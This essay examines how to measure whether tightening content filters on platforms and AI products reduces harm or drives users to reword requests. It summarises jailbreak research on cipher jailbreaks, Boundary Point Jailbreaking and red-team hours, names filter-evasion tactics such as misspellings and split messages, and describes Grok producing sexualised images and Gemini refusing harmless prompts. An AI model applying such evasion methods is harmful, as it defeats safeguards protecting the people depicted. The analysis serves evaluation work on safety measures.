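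Different labellers can also disagree about what is harmful. Al Hasan and Biswas used two language models as judges, which largely agreed on which answers were refusals but disagreed a good deal on which were harmful. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* warns that when an event is very rare, small differences in how the company measures it can significantly change the reported number. A company comparing two months should therefore use the same instructions and labellers for both, and preferably shuffle the samples together so that the labellers don't know which messages came after the change.

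Reading only messages that scored just below the blocking threshold saves effort and finds many borderline cases. But successfully disguised messages often score much lower, so the company would miss the rewordings it wants to count.

Outside researchers can rarely do any of this. Piet and colleagues point out that testing on providers' own traffic would be the most accurate method, but that privacy restrictions rule it out.

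### Silent trials

A company can run a new filter on live traffic and record what it would have flagged, while the old filter still does the blocking and users notice nothing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 with a filter meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

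Real traffic is a clear advantage over a test set, and the company can run both filters on exactly the same messages. But the two refusal rates must be measured the same way. Cunningham and colleagues compare their rate of 0.05% with 0.38% for Anthropic's earlier system. The 0.38% comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) and is the increase in refusals on a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or 19 conversations. It is a share of conversations, while the 0.05% is a share of queries. In the newer paper's own comparison, a system of the older design refused 0.073% of production queries, so the improvement is about a third rather than more than sevenfold.

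A flag rate also counts both correct and incorrect flags, so the company still has to label a sample of them. Since users don't experience the new filter during the trial, they have no reason to reword their messages. In the worked example, a silent trial might have shown the new filter catching 9,000 of the 10,000 monthly attempts. After launch it catches 4,500. The shortfall would strongly suggest that people had changed their behaviour, but the company would still have to read the unflagged messages to learn whether people had stopped trying or had reworded their attempts.

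### Staggered rollouts

Harmful requests rise and fall for reasons unrelated to the filter. A jailbreak may spread on social media, or a news event may make people curious about a poison. A staggered rollout controls for this by giving the new filter first to randomly chosen accounts and leaving the others on the old one for a few weeks.

Suppose half of the accounts get a new filter this month and the other half keep the old one. Labelled samples suggest that 2,000 harmful attempts got through in each half last month. This month, 1,900 get through in the half with the new filter and 2,600 in the half with the old one, because a new jailbreak is going around. Comparing the first half with its own total last month suggests that the new filter stopped 100 attempts, but comparing the two halves this month suggests that it stopped about 700.

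If a company gives half its users the new filter and keeps the other half on the old one, it has to measure the outcome from labelled samples in both halves, because flag counts depend on the filter itself. Users in one half can also affect results in the other. A blocked user may open a second account, land in the half with the old filter and succeed there, which raises the comparison group's total and makes the new filter look better than it is. Someone on the old filter may also pick up a rewording that a user on the new one discovered and posted. Splitting by country or community reduces both problems but leaves fewer groups to compare.

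A rollout doesn't show whether users have moved to other services either. For the most dangerous material, a company may reasonably refuse to leave half its users on a filter with a known hole just to get a more reliable estimate.

### Hours to the first success

For rare and severe harms, red-teamers often report how long they needed to get past the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier system and more than seven hours on the later one. The institute cautions that safeguards improved much less for other topics and other providers.

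More hours should mean that fewer people succeed, but H depends on the effort real users need, which can be much less than the effort of finding the hole. In the 10-minute case, for example, the experts applied a vulnerability that was already public. Even if a hole takes seven hours to find, the service is protected only until somebody posts the result. FAR.AI's measure, the estimated cost in dollars, makes it easier to compare automated attacks with human ones but has the same limitation.

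The comparison is also statistically fragile when successes are rare. Cunningham and colleagues count serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts. Their final system had one in about 198,000 attempts (0.005 per thousand), against two in 226,000 for an earlier version (0.009 per thousand). If the final system were no better than that earlier version, testers would still find one vulnerability or none almost half the time. The red-teamers' total of 1,736 hours isn't enough to distinguish two systems that both fail this rarely.

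### How useful is the answer?

All these methods can count an answer as harmful without measuring how much it helps anyone. AISI makes the same point about its own tests, where a model may comply with a request but give information that is inaccurate or that a novice couldn't use.

Researchers try to measure this with rubrics. For each test question, Cunningham and colleagues had a language model list what a detailed answer should contain, then used further model calls to check which of those things each answer contained. They counted an answer as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards. This cut-off is reasonable for ranking systems, but it discards information about u. A filter change that lowered answers from 60% to 40% of the unguarded model's score would appear to remove the harm completely, while a larger drop, from 95% to 55%, would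 appear to do nothing.

The grader may also not know enough to judge. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by using questions with known answers. They instructed or trained models to refuse harmless maths and biology questions, then jailbroke them and marked the results. They defined the jailbreak tax as

(accuracy without safeguards − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ accuracy without safeguards

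and counted only attempts where the jailbreak got an answer. In terms of the formula for H, u is 1 minus the tax.

The loss of accuracy varied widely between attacks. On school maths, an attack that used another language model to rewrite prompts cut accuracy by about 90%, while one that filled the prompt with examples of compliance barely reduced it. In another test, the researchers reworded sums to seem to be about bombs or drugs, which made Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse most of them. Two attacks then got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by as much as 26%. An attack's success rate had no clear relation to how good the answers were, so it can't be used in place of u.

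Nikolić and colleagues also found that larger models lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones. Later evidence suggests that more capable models lose less. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using harmless science questions in place of dangerous ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6, the most capable model they tested, lost 7.7% when set to think for as long as possible. Nineteen of the jailbreaks used ciphers, which the stronger models were better at decoding. More capable Claude models have since come out and may well lose even less.

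Some loss remains on harder work. Across models, accuracy fell by 21.8% on the benchmark that required the most reasoning and by 12.0% on the one that required the least. In a preliminary test where a version of Opus 4.6 carried out a task as an agent, the average loss was 40%. Multiple-choice scores can also understate the damage, because guessing earns marks. Cunningham and colleagues report that one attack cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, when guessing among the four options would have scored 25%.

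The average over 28 jailbreaks isn't quite the u that a company needs, because most of them failed to get past Anthropic's current filter. An automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which searches for a string of text to put in front of a question, got past it in 92% to 100% of cases and reduced the models' accuracy by less than 5%. Zhu and colleagues found that longer and more elaborate jailbreaks generally did more damage to the answers, so a tighter filter that forced people to use them could lower u. With the automated attack, however, the strings that worked best against the filter did no more damage than the others.

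Whether a tightening reduced harm can depend on the size of these losses. In the worked example, rewording raised the number of attempts that got through from 4,000 to 5,500. If c stayed the same and the original answers were fully useful, a 27% loss of usefulness in the answers to reworded requests would leave H unchanged. H would fall by 8% with Haiku 4.5's average loss, even though more attempts got through, and rise by 27% with Opus 4.6's.

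## What did people do when platforms and search engines banned more terms?

Platforms and search engines were banning words long before companies put filters on chatbots. Much more evidence is available about these older bans, because outsiders can collect public posts and look up how often people search for a term, but can't read private chats with a model. There is evidence of both displacement and deterrence. On Instagram and Roblox, people reworded what the platform had tried to stop. On Google and Pornhub, searches for child sexual abuse material became less common after the companies began blocking them or answering them with warnings.

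### New spellings on Instagram

Around April 2012, Instagram restricted hashtags (labels that let other users find a post) that promoted eating disorders. It blocked searches for some and put a content advisory on others, but left the posts up. Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016), in *Thyghgapp*, studied the aftermath using 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. They identified 17 restricted tags, collected altered spellings with search patterns and checked the results by hand. They found 672 variants, or about 40 for each original tag.

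Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, used the same collection to measure how far the spellings had moved from the original tags. They used edit distance, the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the original into the variant. "Sandwhich", for example, is one edit away from "sandwich". Of roughly 2.4 million posts, 51.9% contained at least one variant, and nearly all of those contained none of the 17 original tags. The share of posts with a variant was 13.1 percentage points higher after the ban than before.

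The variants also moved further from the originals. Those one edit away became slightly less common over time, once the researchers adjusted for how long each person had been posting. The odds that a post contained a variant four edits away grew by about 3.5% to 4% a week, depending on the statistical model, or six- to eightfold over a year. But edit distance can exaggerate how hard a variant is to catch. Many of the most popular distant variants just added digits, underscores or repeated letters, which a filter that normalises text can strip out.

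Spelling might have drifted without any ban, so the researchers also looked at Twitter, which had not restricted these tags. Only 15.0% of 4,043 tweets from January 2012 to June 2014 contained a variant, and the share didn't change significantly when Instagram introduced its ban. The sample is small, but a jump as large as Instagram's would have been obvious. Twitter's variants were also much closer to the original spellings, with only 23 of the 608 tweets that used variants containing one more than a single edit away. The two sites had somewhat different users, but the ban is still the most plausible explanation for most of the difference between them.

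The Twitter figure is a useful baseline too, because nobody there needed to evade a ban. The 672 variants include an ordinary plural and an adjective, so some Instagram posts weren't evading a ban either. The 51.9% may be too high, because the researchers couldn't search for banned tags directly and could easily have missed posts that carried only a banned tag.

Newcomers drove the change. People were most likely to use variants, and used those furthest from the standard spelling, in their first ten weeks of posting with these tags. Those who would go on to post for longer were slightly more likely to use variants than those who soon left. Over time, people who stayed returned towards standard spelling, while later arrivals used variants that were even further from it. Perhaps the newcomers wanted to prove that they belonged. But Stewart and colleagues also suggest that some were old members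 whose accounts Instagram had closed, returning under new names and taking more care not to lose the next account. If so, the same people were learning from the ban to disguise their posts better. The data identify only accounts, so they can't show whether this happened.

A strange spelling didn't cost anyone their audience. Posts with more distant variants received slightly more likes than other posts, though no more comments.

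*Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016), Georgia Tech's announcement of the first study, states that the ban made matters worse. The evidence is that posts with variant tags mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts from the wider eating-disorder community. But the people in the greatest distress may have been the most determined to keep posting. The data also don't include anyone who gave up after the ban, or who never found the community because a search returned nothing. Many people reworded their tags, but it is unclear whether the ban increased or reduced harm on Instagram.

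Chancellor proposed keeping the tags searchable and showing links to help organisations when someone selected one. Pornhub later tried something similar for a much more serious kind of search.

### Algospeak

Since about 2021, people have called this kind of substitution "algospeak", from "algorithm" and "-speak". It includes altered spellings, sound-alikes, emoji and code words used to get past automated moderation. In a 2022 poll, nearly a third of American social media users said they had used emoji or alternative phrases for this purpose.

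Users often don't know which words a platform restricts. Many people on TikTok avoid words related to sex, although a company spokeswoman said that plenty of popular videos discuss such topics. A rumour about a blocklist can therefore change how people write even if the platform hasn't blocked any new words.

Much algospeak is harmless or even helpful. Survivors of sexual violence use it to support one another without a filter removing the conversation. But anti-vaccination groups on Facebook also used it to disguise their names. A rise in coded posts is therefore good evidence that people are trying to avoid a filter, but not that harmful content has increased.

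### Players who kept typing

Roblox is an online gaming platform with nearly 144 million daily users, many of them children. When its filter flags something in a chat message, it replaces that text with hash signs and often leaves the rest visible. Players can see which words to change and try again within seconds.

Kaushik and Hasan (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, recorded public chat in four popular games during 2024 and 2025 and converted the video to text, which gave them 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users. Roblox had masked at least part of 88,273 of these messages (4.3%). To see what users did after being blocked by the filter, the researchers closely read 12,612 messages involving 94 users whom it had blocked before.

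Roblox players most often spread the blocked content over several short messages. Others restated it in a different notation, changed the spelling, swapped letters for symbols or used abbreviations that the surrounding messages made clear. Some worked by trial and error. One user who wanted to name another app tried an abbreviation, commented on the filter's behavior and then described the name piece by piece. Players got a good deal past the filter even though it is more than a plain blocklist. It sometimes masks whole phrases, and the company describes it as using AI to take account of context.

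The researchers chose the 94 from users with at least seven masked messages, because heavy users supply the most examples of evasion. This is a sensible way to build a catalogue of techniques, but it can't show how common evasion is. Suppose 1,000 players have a message blocked for the first time. 700 give up at once, 200 find a wording that works on the second or third try, and 100 carry on until they have seven or more masked messages. Researchers who read only the chats of the last 100 would see persistence almost everywhere, whether or not any other players had given up. They would also miss the 200 who got past the filter quickly.

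Players who persisted didn't always get past the filter. For some of the players eligible for close reading, Roblox had masked at least part of every recorded message.

Even if the researchers had read everyone's messages, they wouldn't have known why a player vanished after one masked message. They could record players only while connected to the same game server, and they reconnected every hour to sample other servers. The player may have given up, moved to another server or logged off. The study also didn't follow a change in the filter, so it shows how some people respond to being blocked, but not whether a stricter filter would produce more of that behaviour.

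### Searches that stopped

In July 2013, the British prime minister called on Google and Microsoft to act against searches for child sexual abuse material. Both companies outlined plans, and in November they announced that they were removing such material from their search indexes, filtering results and showing warnings for certain searches.

Steel (2015), in *Web-based child pornography*, used Google's public search statistics to track 72 English terms from January 2011 to August 2014. Searches for these terms fell by 67%, starting in July 2013, while searches for adult pornography held steady. The 67% is an average across terms, each scaled to its own past volume, so a rare term counts as much as a common one and total searches may have fallen by more or less than 67%.

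Steel checked whether people had moved to Yandex, a Russian search engine that had not introduced similar measures, and found that searches there for the same terms neither rose nor fell. This is fairly strong evidence against a mass move, since Google is so much larger that even a small fraction of its lost searches would probably have been visible on Yandex. But people may have moved to peer-to-peer networks or anonymous sites on the dark web, which Steel could not measure.

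People may also have changed their search terms. About a fifth of the most popular terms in 2014 differed from those in 2009. Steel partly accounted for this by building a new list, starting with older terms and following the related searches that Google and Yandex reported. This method would find new terms that people used alongside the old ones, but miss code words unconnected to them.

It's also unclear which measure caused the fall. Searches began dropping in July, when the story was making headlines, but the companies didn't announce their measures in detail until November. Some people may have stopped because they feared the police, others because a warning scared them, and others because they no longer found anything on Google. A company that copied only the blocklist would have no particular reason to expect the same result.

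The warnings are easier to examine on Pornhub. In February 2021, its British site began showing one to anyone who entered a listed search term. The message explained that such material is illegal and pointed to Stop It Now, an anonymous support service. In March 2022, Pornhub added a simple chatbot with prewritten replies. In *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024) assessed the project for the Internet Watch Foundation, which had developed the chatbot.

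The site displayed about 4.4 million warnings by August 2023. In one year of detailed data, 2.18 million sessions received at least one warning, and almost 82% of those received only one. Only 5,637 sessions were in a group that kept triggering warnings and seemed unaffected by them. The share of all searches that triggered a warning fell from 0.101% in July 2021 to 0.080% in July 2022.

People who saw a warning usually stayed on the site. Even those whose first action there was a search for a listed term went on to watch about as many videos as other warned users. The researchers interpret this as a move to legal pornography. A company should welcome this kind of displacement, because the person stays on the service and looks at something lawful instead.

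However, the 82% figure overstates how many people stopped. Pornhub identified sessions by a browser cookie, so one person using private browsing could appear as several sessions with one warning each. Some listed terms were ambiguous, so a person looking for something legal could trigger a single warning by accident. Other people may have switched to an unlisted term.

That last possibility is less worrying because the list was long and growing. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *reThink chatbot evaluation*, it held more than 28,000 terms in several languages, and Pornhub's owner constantly updated it. New entries should push the number of warnings up if people behave as before, so a fall despite them is more convincing than a fall in searches for a fixed list. But there are no data from before the first warning in 2021, so nobody can say how much effect the warning itself had.

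The evidence for the chatbot is mixed. Pornhub switched it off for most of July 2023, and the share of searches triggering a warning was then 0.088%, higher than in the previous July, which suggests the chatbot had been helping. But after it came back in August, the share was statistically indistinguishable from its level before Pornhub introduced the chatbot. Only about four weeks of data were available after its return, and Pornhub had changed the wording of the warning twice that spring and summer. Few people used the chatbot to get help. It appeared about 2.8 million times and led to 1,656 requests for more information, 490 visits to the Stop It Now website and at least 68 calls or chats. If the project reduced searches, it did so mostly by discouraging people rather than getting them into counselling.

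### Closing the meeting place

Reddit, a site made up of many thousands of discussion communities, has tried removing whole communities instead of words. In 2015 it banned several devoted to hatred. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) reports a finding by Chandrasekharan and colleagues that members who stayed on Reddit afterwards reduced their hate speech by at least 80%.

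A ban like this takes away the audience as well as the topic, so members lose the place where a new code word could catch on. Other communities may not tolerate the same talk. But the 80% applies only to people who stayed on Reddit and excludes anyone who left and carried on elsewhere.

In a larger ban in June 2020, Reddit closed about 2,000 communities, and 15.6% of the affected users left the site, according to earlier research summarised in *Beyond Trial-and-Error* (Tessa, Cima and colleagues, 2024). Those who stayed generally wrote fewer toxic comments, but a small group became far more toxic. Average toxicity can therefore fall while the worst users get worse, which matters if they cause most of the harm.

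Milder measures had achieved less. In 2019, Reddit "quarantined" r/The_Donald, a large community of Trump supporters. This made the community harder to find but did not reduce its racist and misogynistic language. Members of a hidden group can still talk to one another, much as users did on Instagram.

Srinivasan and colleagues isolated the effect of a single removal unusually well. They studied ChangeMyView, a Reddit community for civil argument where moderators remove comments that break the rules and usually explain why. Someone who has just broken a rule may behave better afterwards simply because they have calmed down. To separate this from the effect of the removal, the researchers used comments that some people wrote after breaking a rule but before moderators acted, which often took hours.

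Removal made people less likely to break the rules again straight away, but the researchers found no evidence that it made their language less toxic or their arguments more persuasive. ChangeMyView temporarily bans anyone with three removals in six months, so the drop in rule-breaking may be partly due to the threat of a ban.

### What separates the cases

| Case | What the company restricted | Could users teach one another new terms? | What users saw | What researchers observed |
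|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, 2012 | Searches for eating-disorder tags | Yes, by posting them | Empty results for some tags, an advisory on others | More variants, further from the originals |
| Roblox, 2024–25 | Parts of chat messages | Yes, in the same chat | Hash signs | Repeated rewording by heavily filtered users |
| Google, 2013–14 | Searches for child abuse material, and the results | Not through the search box, though forums existed elsewhere | A warning | 67% fewer searches for known terms |
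| Pornhub UK, 2021–23 | Searches for child abuse material | Not through the search box | A warning and an offer of help | Fewer searches for listed terms |
| Reddit, 2015 | Whole communities | Not in the banned communities | The closure | At least 80% less hate speech from those who stayed |

People reworded banned terms most visibly when they were part of a group and the platform let the conversation continue. Searches fell where people acted alone, received a warning and were looking for something that could lead to prison. We can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of the criminal law in these cases. Instagram also put advisories on some eating disorder tags, and people invented variants anyway, but they didn't risk arrest for posting, and a content advisory about eating disorders is far less threatening than a warning about child abuse material.

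The research methods probably exaggerate the contrast as well. The Instagram and Roblox researchers studied people who were still posting, so they were bound to find rewording and miss anyone who had quit. Steel and Scanlan's team counted searches for known terms, a method that would pick up people stopping but miss many who had reworded. A fall in that count, like a fall in a company's flag counts, can therefore hide a change of vocabulary. I would guess that some people reworded and others quit in all of these cases, but nobody has measured the proportions.

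### When nobody else has to learn the word

A new hashtag is useless until other people search for it. This slows the spread of new terms on social media and makes them easier to detect, since moderators can watch a variant become popular. Someone chatting privately with a language model needs only a wording the model can process, and can use it just once. A company may therefore see a thousand different wordings a few times each, whereas Instagram saw a few hundred variants repeated across more than a million posts. Adding popular new terms to a blocklist is thus likely to help much less with language models.

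On the other hand, a private chat has no community to teach evasion. Users get no likes for a clever misspelling and don't need one to fit in. Unless they find a working method on a forum, they have to discover their own, and many may not bother. The Instagram results therefore show how readily people can reword things, but they are a poor guide to how many chatbot users will reword a request.

The search studies resemble a private chat more closely, because a person types alone and gets an immediate response. A warning or an offer of help might well discourage some chatbot users too, particularly those acting on impulse or unsure whether what they want is legal. The comparison is weaker for someone seeking help with a task that carries no obvious risk of prosecution.

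Google also removed abuse material from its index, so a searcher who used an unlisted term had less to find. Adding entries to a chatbot's blocklist, however, doesn't change what the model knows. If a reworded request gets through and the model doesn't refuse it, the answer may be as useful as it was before the ban.

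## What happened when AI companies tightened filters on their products?

AI companies have repeatedly tightened their filters within days of bad publicity, and reporters or security firms have then tried to get past the new version. Much of the public evidence comes from those tests. The evidence is better for Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok posts many of its pictures openly on X, Musk's social network, so outsiders could count them before and after xAI imposed limits.

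### Blocked phrases at Microsoft and OpenAI

In January 2024, sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. The news site 404 Media traced them to a chat group whose members misspelled celebrities' names to get past the filter on Designer, Microsoft's image generator. Microsoft closed that gap.

Two months later, a Microsoft engineer complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that the image tool in Copilot, the company's AI assistant, drew violent and sexual pictures in response to innocent requests. Within days, the broadcaster CNBC found that Copilot was refusing phrases from CNBC's report on the complaint, such as "pro choice". Microsoft had even blocked a misspelling of that phrase. But a request for a car accident still produced pictures of pools of blood and disfigured faces. Blocking phrases didn't stop the model from adding gore to ordinary scenes, and it hindered people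 making harmless posters about abortion.

In October 2025, users of OpenAI's new video app, Sora 2, were making clips of famous cartoon characters and dead celebrities. OpenAI promised rights holders more control, began rejecting many requests that named protected characters, and paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. at his estate's request. Many users complained that the app now refused too much. 404 Media showed that altered names and descriptions could still produce characters the app refused to generate by name.

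### Grok's flood of images

By late 2025, anyone on X could reply to a photo and ask Grok to edit it, and Grok would post the result in the same thread. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over roughly the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. They estimate that at least 41% were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 images and classed about 65% as sexualised images of men, women or children. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children.

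According to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), simple, direct requests worked, so users didn't need to evade anything. In that situation, even a crude restriction can greatly reduce harmful output, because most users have never had to reword a request.

Around 8 January, X restricted image creation through the Grok account to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it announced that it had stopped the account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also blocked users from generating such images in countries where they are illegal. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) describes the subscription rule as a way to keep anonymous users from abusing the tool. A paywall may deter people whom a content filter wouldn't, because a company can identify paying customers more easily.

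AI Forensics found that 53% of Grok's images between 25 December and 1 January showed people in minimal attire. By 13–14 January, the share was below 10%. Most of that fall must have come before X's second announcement, so either X had already begun changing the filter or the paywall had changed who was asking. KVIA's *Elon Musk’s Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry* (2026) gives some evidence for the first explanation. In tests by the software company Copyleaks, Grok handled requests for such images in several inconsistent ways and sometimes didn't use the person the user had specified. Copyleaks concluded that X was experimenting with more than one mechanism.

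The total number of images fell too. AI Forensics reports that verified users, who are mostly paying subscribers, had made 22% of the images before the paywall and made virtually all of them afterwards. If they carried on at the same rate and nobody else subscribed, the number of images of people in minimal attire fell to about

0.22 × (10 ÷ 53) ≈ 0.04

or 4% of its earlier level. This is only a rough estimate. Some people may have subscribed in order to continue, and a craze that took off with a joke by Musk would probably have faded to some extent anyway. But the restrictions very likely explain a large part of the drop on X.

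### What still got through

The limits had gaps in what they banned and in where they applied. Conger and colleagues found that after the second change, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in similar garments that covered slightly more. Quartz reports that slightly reworded requests sometimes produced sexualised edits in a test by the technology site The Verge.

Reuters found that Grok often complied with requests that hadn't been reworded to evade its filters. Nine Reuters reporters gave Grok photos of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. According to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests on 14–16 January (82%) and with 29 of 43 on 27–28 January (67%). Reuters couldn't tell whether xAI had changed anything in between.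 If nothing had changed, a difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in ten.

The reporters hadn't disguised their intentions. In 31 of the first 45 successful cases, they had warned Grok that the person in the photo was particularly vulnerable. Their results therefore show that the limits missed many plainly abusive requests, but provide little evidence about evasion. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama all refused the same or nearly the same requests, so it was possible to build a chatbot that refused them.

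Across both rounds, 24 requests produced no sexualised image, but Grok called the request inappropriate in only seven of them. In others, it gave no reply, showed a generic error or produced a picture of somebody else. Someone who sees an error message may think the service has broken and try again, so a block that looks like a fault probably deters fewer people than a clear refusal.

The restrictions also didn't cover Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. AI Forensics examined two thousand user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Without a matching sample from December, we can't tell how many people had moved there from X, and a count of public posts on X would miss anyone who did switch to the app. In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes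 of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that WIRED had found fully explicit videos made with Grok's image and video tool.

### Grok two months later

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, studied what remained on X after both changes. They collected about two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could still retrieve the images for 50,041.

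The researchers used Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, to read the text and compare the pictures. It flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. One researcher then checked each conversation and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the image conversations. In 57 of the confirmed cases, users presented themselves as the person in the picture and so may have consented.

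The 3.05% could be too low. The researchers tested the model on 200 conversations, half of which it had flagged, and reported that it recognised 98.5% of the abusive requests, which means it missed about one. But the unflagged half of the test represented more than 47,000 conversations. If one in every hundred of those was an abusive case the model missed, there would be about 470 more, which would raise the share to about 4%. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single miss, but it shows that a detector can score almost perfectly on a balanced test and still miss a good deal of abuse in real traffic.

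It's tempting to compare the 3% with the figures from the height of the craze, but they measure different things.

| Period | Counted by | What they counted | Share of images or conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 December – 1 January | AI Forensics | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| 29 December – 8 January | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Sexualised images of anyone | About 65% |
| 31 December – 8 January | Conger and colleagues | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
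| 13–14 January | AI Forensics | People in minimal attire | Below 10% |
| 19 February – 27 March | Fontana and colleagues | Sexualised images of real people, made at a user's explicit request | 3.05% |

The last row excludes invented people and sexualised pictures that nobody had explicitly requested, while the earlier counts could include both. Fontana and colleagues have no data from before the limits and say they can't tell whether abuse rose or fell. Only the two AI Forensics rows come from the same group and use the same description of what it counted.

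X had named bikinis in its announcement, and only 5.2% of the confirmed cases involved replacing someone's clothes with swimwear. Requests to make existing clothing more revealing appeared in 60.4%, and changes to other sexualised outfits were also common. (A case could fall into several categories.) These figures are consistent with users switching to edits that the filter didn't recognise. But the sample contains only requests that Grok fulfilled, so swimwear would also make up a smaller share if the filter blocked most bikini requests and users asked for everything else as often as before.

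Many of these requests would be difficult for any blocklist to catch because the words can be innocent and the abuse apparent only from the pictures. A user might attach one picture of a person and another of a costume and ask Grok to combine them, or ask for a different pose or fabric. Qwen3.5 could process the pictures, and a filter that blocked everything it flagged would have stopped all 1,526 confirmed cases. It would also have blocked 1,117 (about 2.3%) of the conversations that the researcher didn't confirm as abusive.

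#### A few persistent users

The 1,526 cases came from 839 users. Most appeared only once, but the 170 who appeared more than once accounted for 56.2% of the cases, and the nine most active accounted for 20.3%. The true concentration is probably higher, because the researchers collected only part of Grok's traffic, and a user with one case in the sample may have had others outside it.

This pattern makes it worth acting against accounts as well as wordings. If X had closed each account after its first confirmed case, and nobody had returned under a new name, 687 of the cases in the sample (45%) wouldn't have happened. However, X would have had to detect each first case afterwards, because Grok had accepted the request.

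The study doesn't show what people did after a refusal or what proportion of abusive requests Grok's safeguards stopped. The two million conversations may well include refused requests, but the researchers analysed only those in which Grok had made an image. Fontana and colleagues do mention an audit by Lefkowitz (2026) of 43 incidents, which identified substitute terms that users had adopted to get past the safeguards. Some ordinary users, not only testers, were therefore rewording their requests. Because the audit covered only known incidents, it can't show how many others tried and failed, or gave up.

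### ChatGPT's image safeguards

Mindgard, a British company that looks for security weaknesses in AI systems, got past ChatGPT's image safeguards twice in the first half of 2026, and says it did so again after each fix. According to Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026), the company found the first weakness on 1 January, told OpenAI on 28 January and published its findings on 19 February. In that case, ChatGPT had sexualised pictures of real and invented people. According to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Mindgard adjusted the same prompt and kept getting worrying pictures.

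The second case started with a harmless prompt that had become popular online as a joke. Mindgard altered it slightly, and ChatGPT produced graphic violent and sexual images that the prompt hadn't explicitly requested. Mindgard reported this to OpenAI in May. The Ukrainian site InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026) reports that when the BBC covered the story in June, OpenAI said it had introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt. The researchers said they had since found other ways past the safeguards, and TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026) reports their claim that small changes to prompts still worked.

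A filter on requests is poorly suited to this problem because the prompt asks for nothing forbidden. A blocklist has no word to match, and a classifier may find little to flag. OpenAI also uses a reasoning model to check the finished picture before the user sees it, but Malwarebytes points out that this didn't stop the images either. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, published in April, between the two reports, states that the new image model's core safeguards rest on the same foundations as its predecessor's, with some additions.

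In its June statement, OpenAI did not specify which part of the system it had changed. If it only taught the request filter to recognise the reported prompt and similar ones, an unfamiliar prompt would still reach the same model and the same check on the finished picture. That would explain why small changes to the wording worked. A better check on the picture would cover many wordings, including ones nobody has tried yet.

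Mindgard's successes show that a skilled tester could get past the repaired safeguards, but not how common such evasion was among ChatGPT's users. The fix would have prevented a lot of harmful images if it stopped everyone who had copied the prompt from a website and failed only against specialists, but few if a curious user could defeat it by changing one word. To establish which was the case, OpenAI or Mindgard would have to publish how often the prompts worked before and after the change, and how many attempts the new versions took. Mindgard makes its money from finding such weaknesses, so it has a reason to publicise its successes.

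According to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), Mindgard said in July that the same approach worked on Grok and supplied a video as evidence. When Axios tried the prompt, Grok repeatedly refused. Mindgard answered that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. Both accounts could be accurate, because a prompt that works only occasionally will usually fail in a handful of tries but succeed at least once in a long series.

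### When harmless requests fail

In late August 2026, users of Google's Gemini app complained that it had begun to refuse ordinary requests. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), a post on an anonymous blog, links the complaints to an update from around 26 August. Users said the app blocked fiction that mentioned blood or injury. One said it treated a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, as a security risk. The app's rating in Google's Play Store reportedly fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars in the reviews that followed.

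The complaints are good evidence that the update annoyed many people, but they are rather weak evidence that Google had tightened a filter. Google's release notes mentioned only "the latest advances from our models", and a new model can refuse more requests even if the filter around it hasn't changed. People who review an app just after an unpopular update are also not typical users. Developers did report that answers disappeared partway through in AI Studio, Google's tool for programmers, even with the adjustable safety settings switched off. That would suggest that answers go through a separate check that customers can't control.

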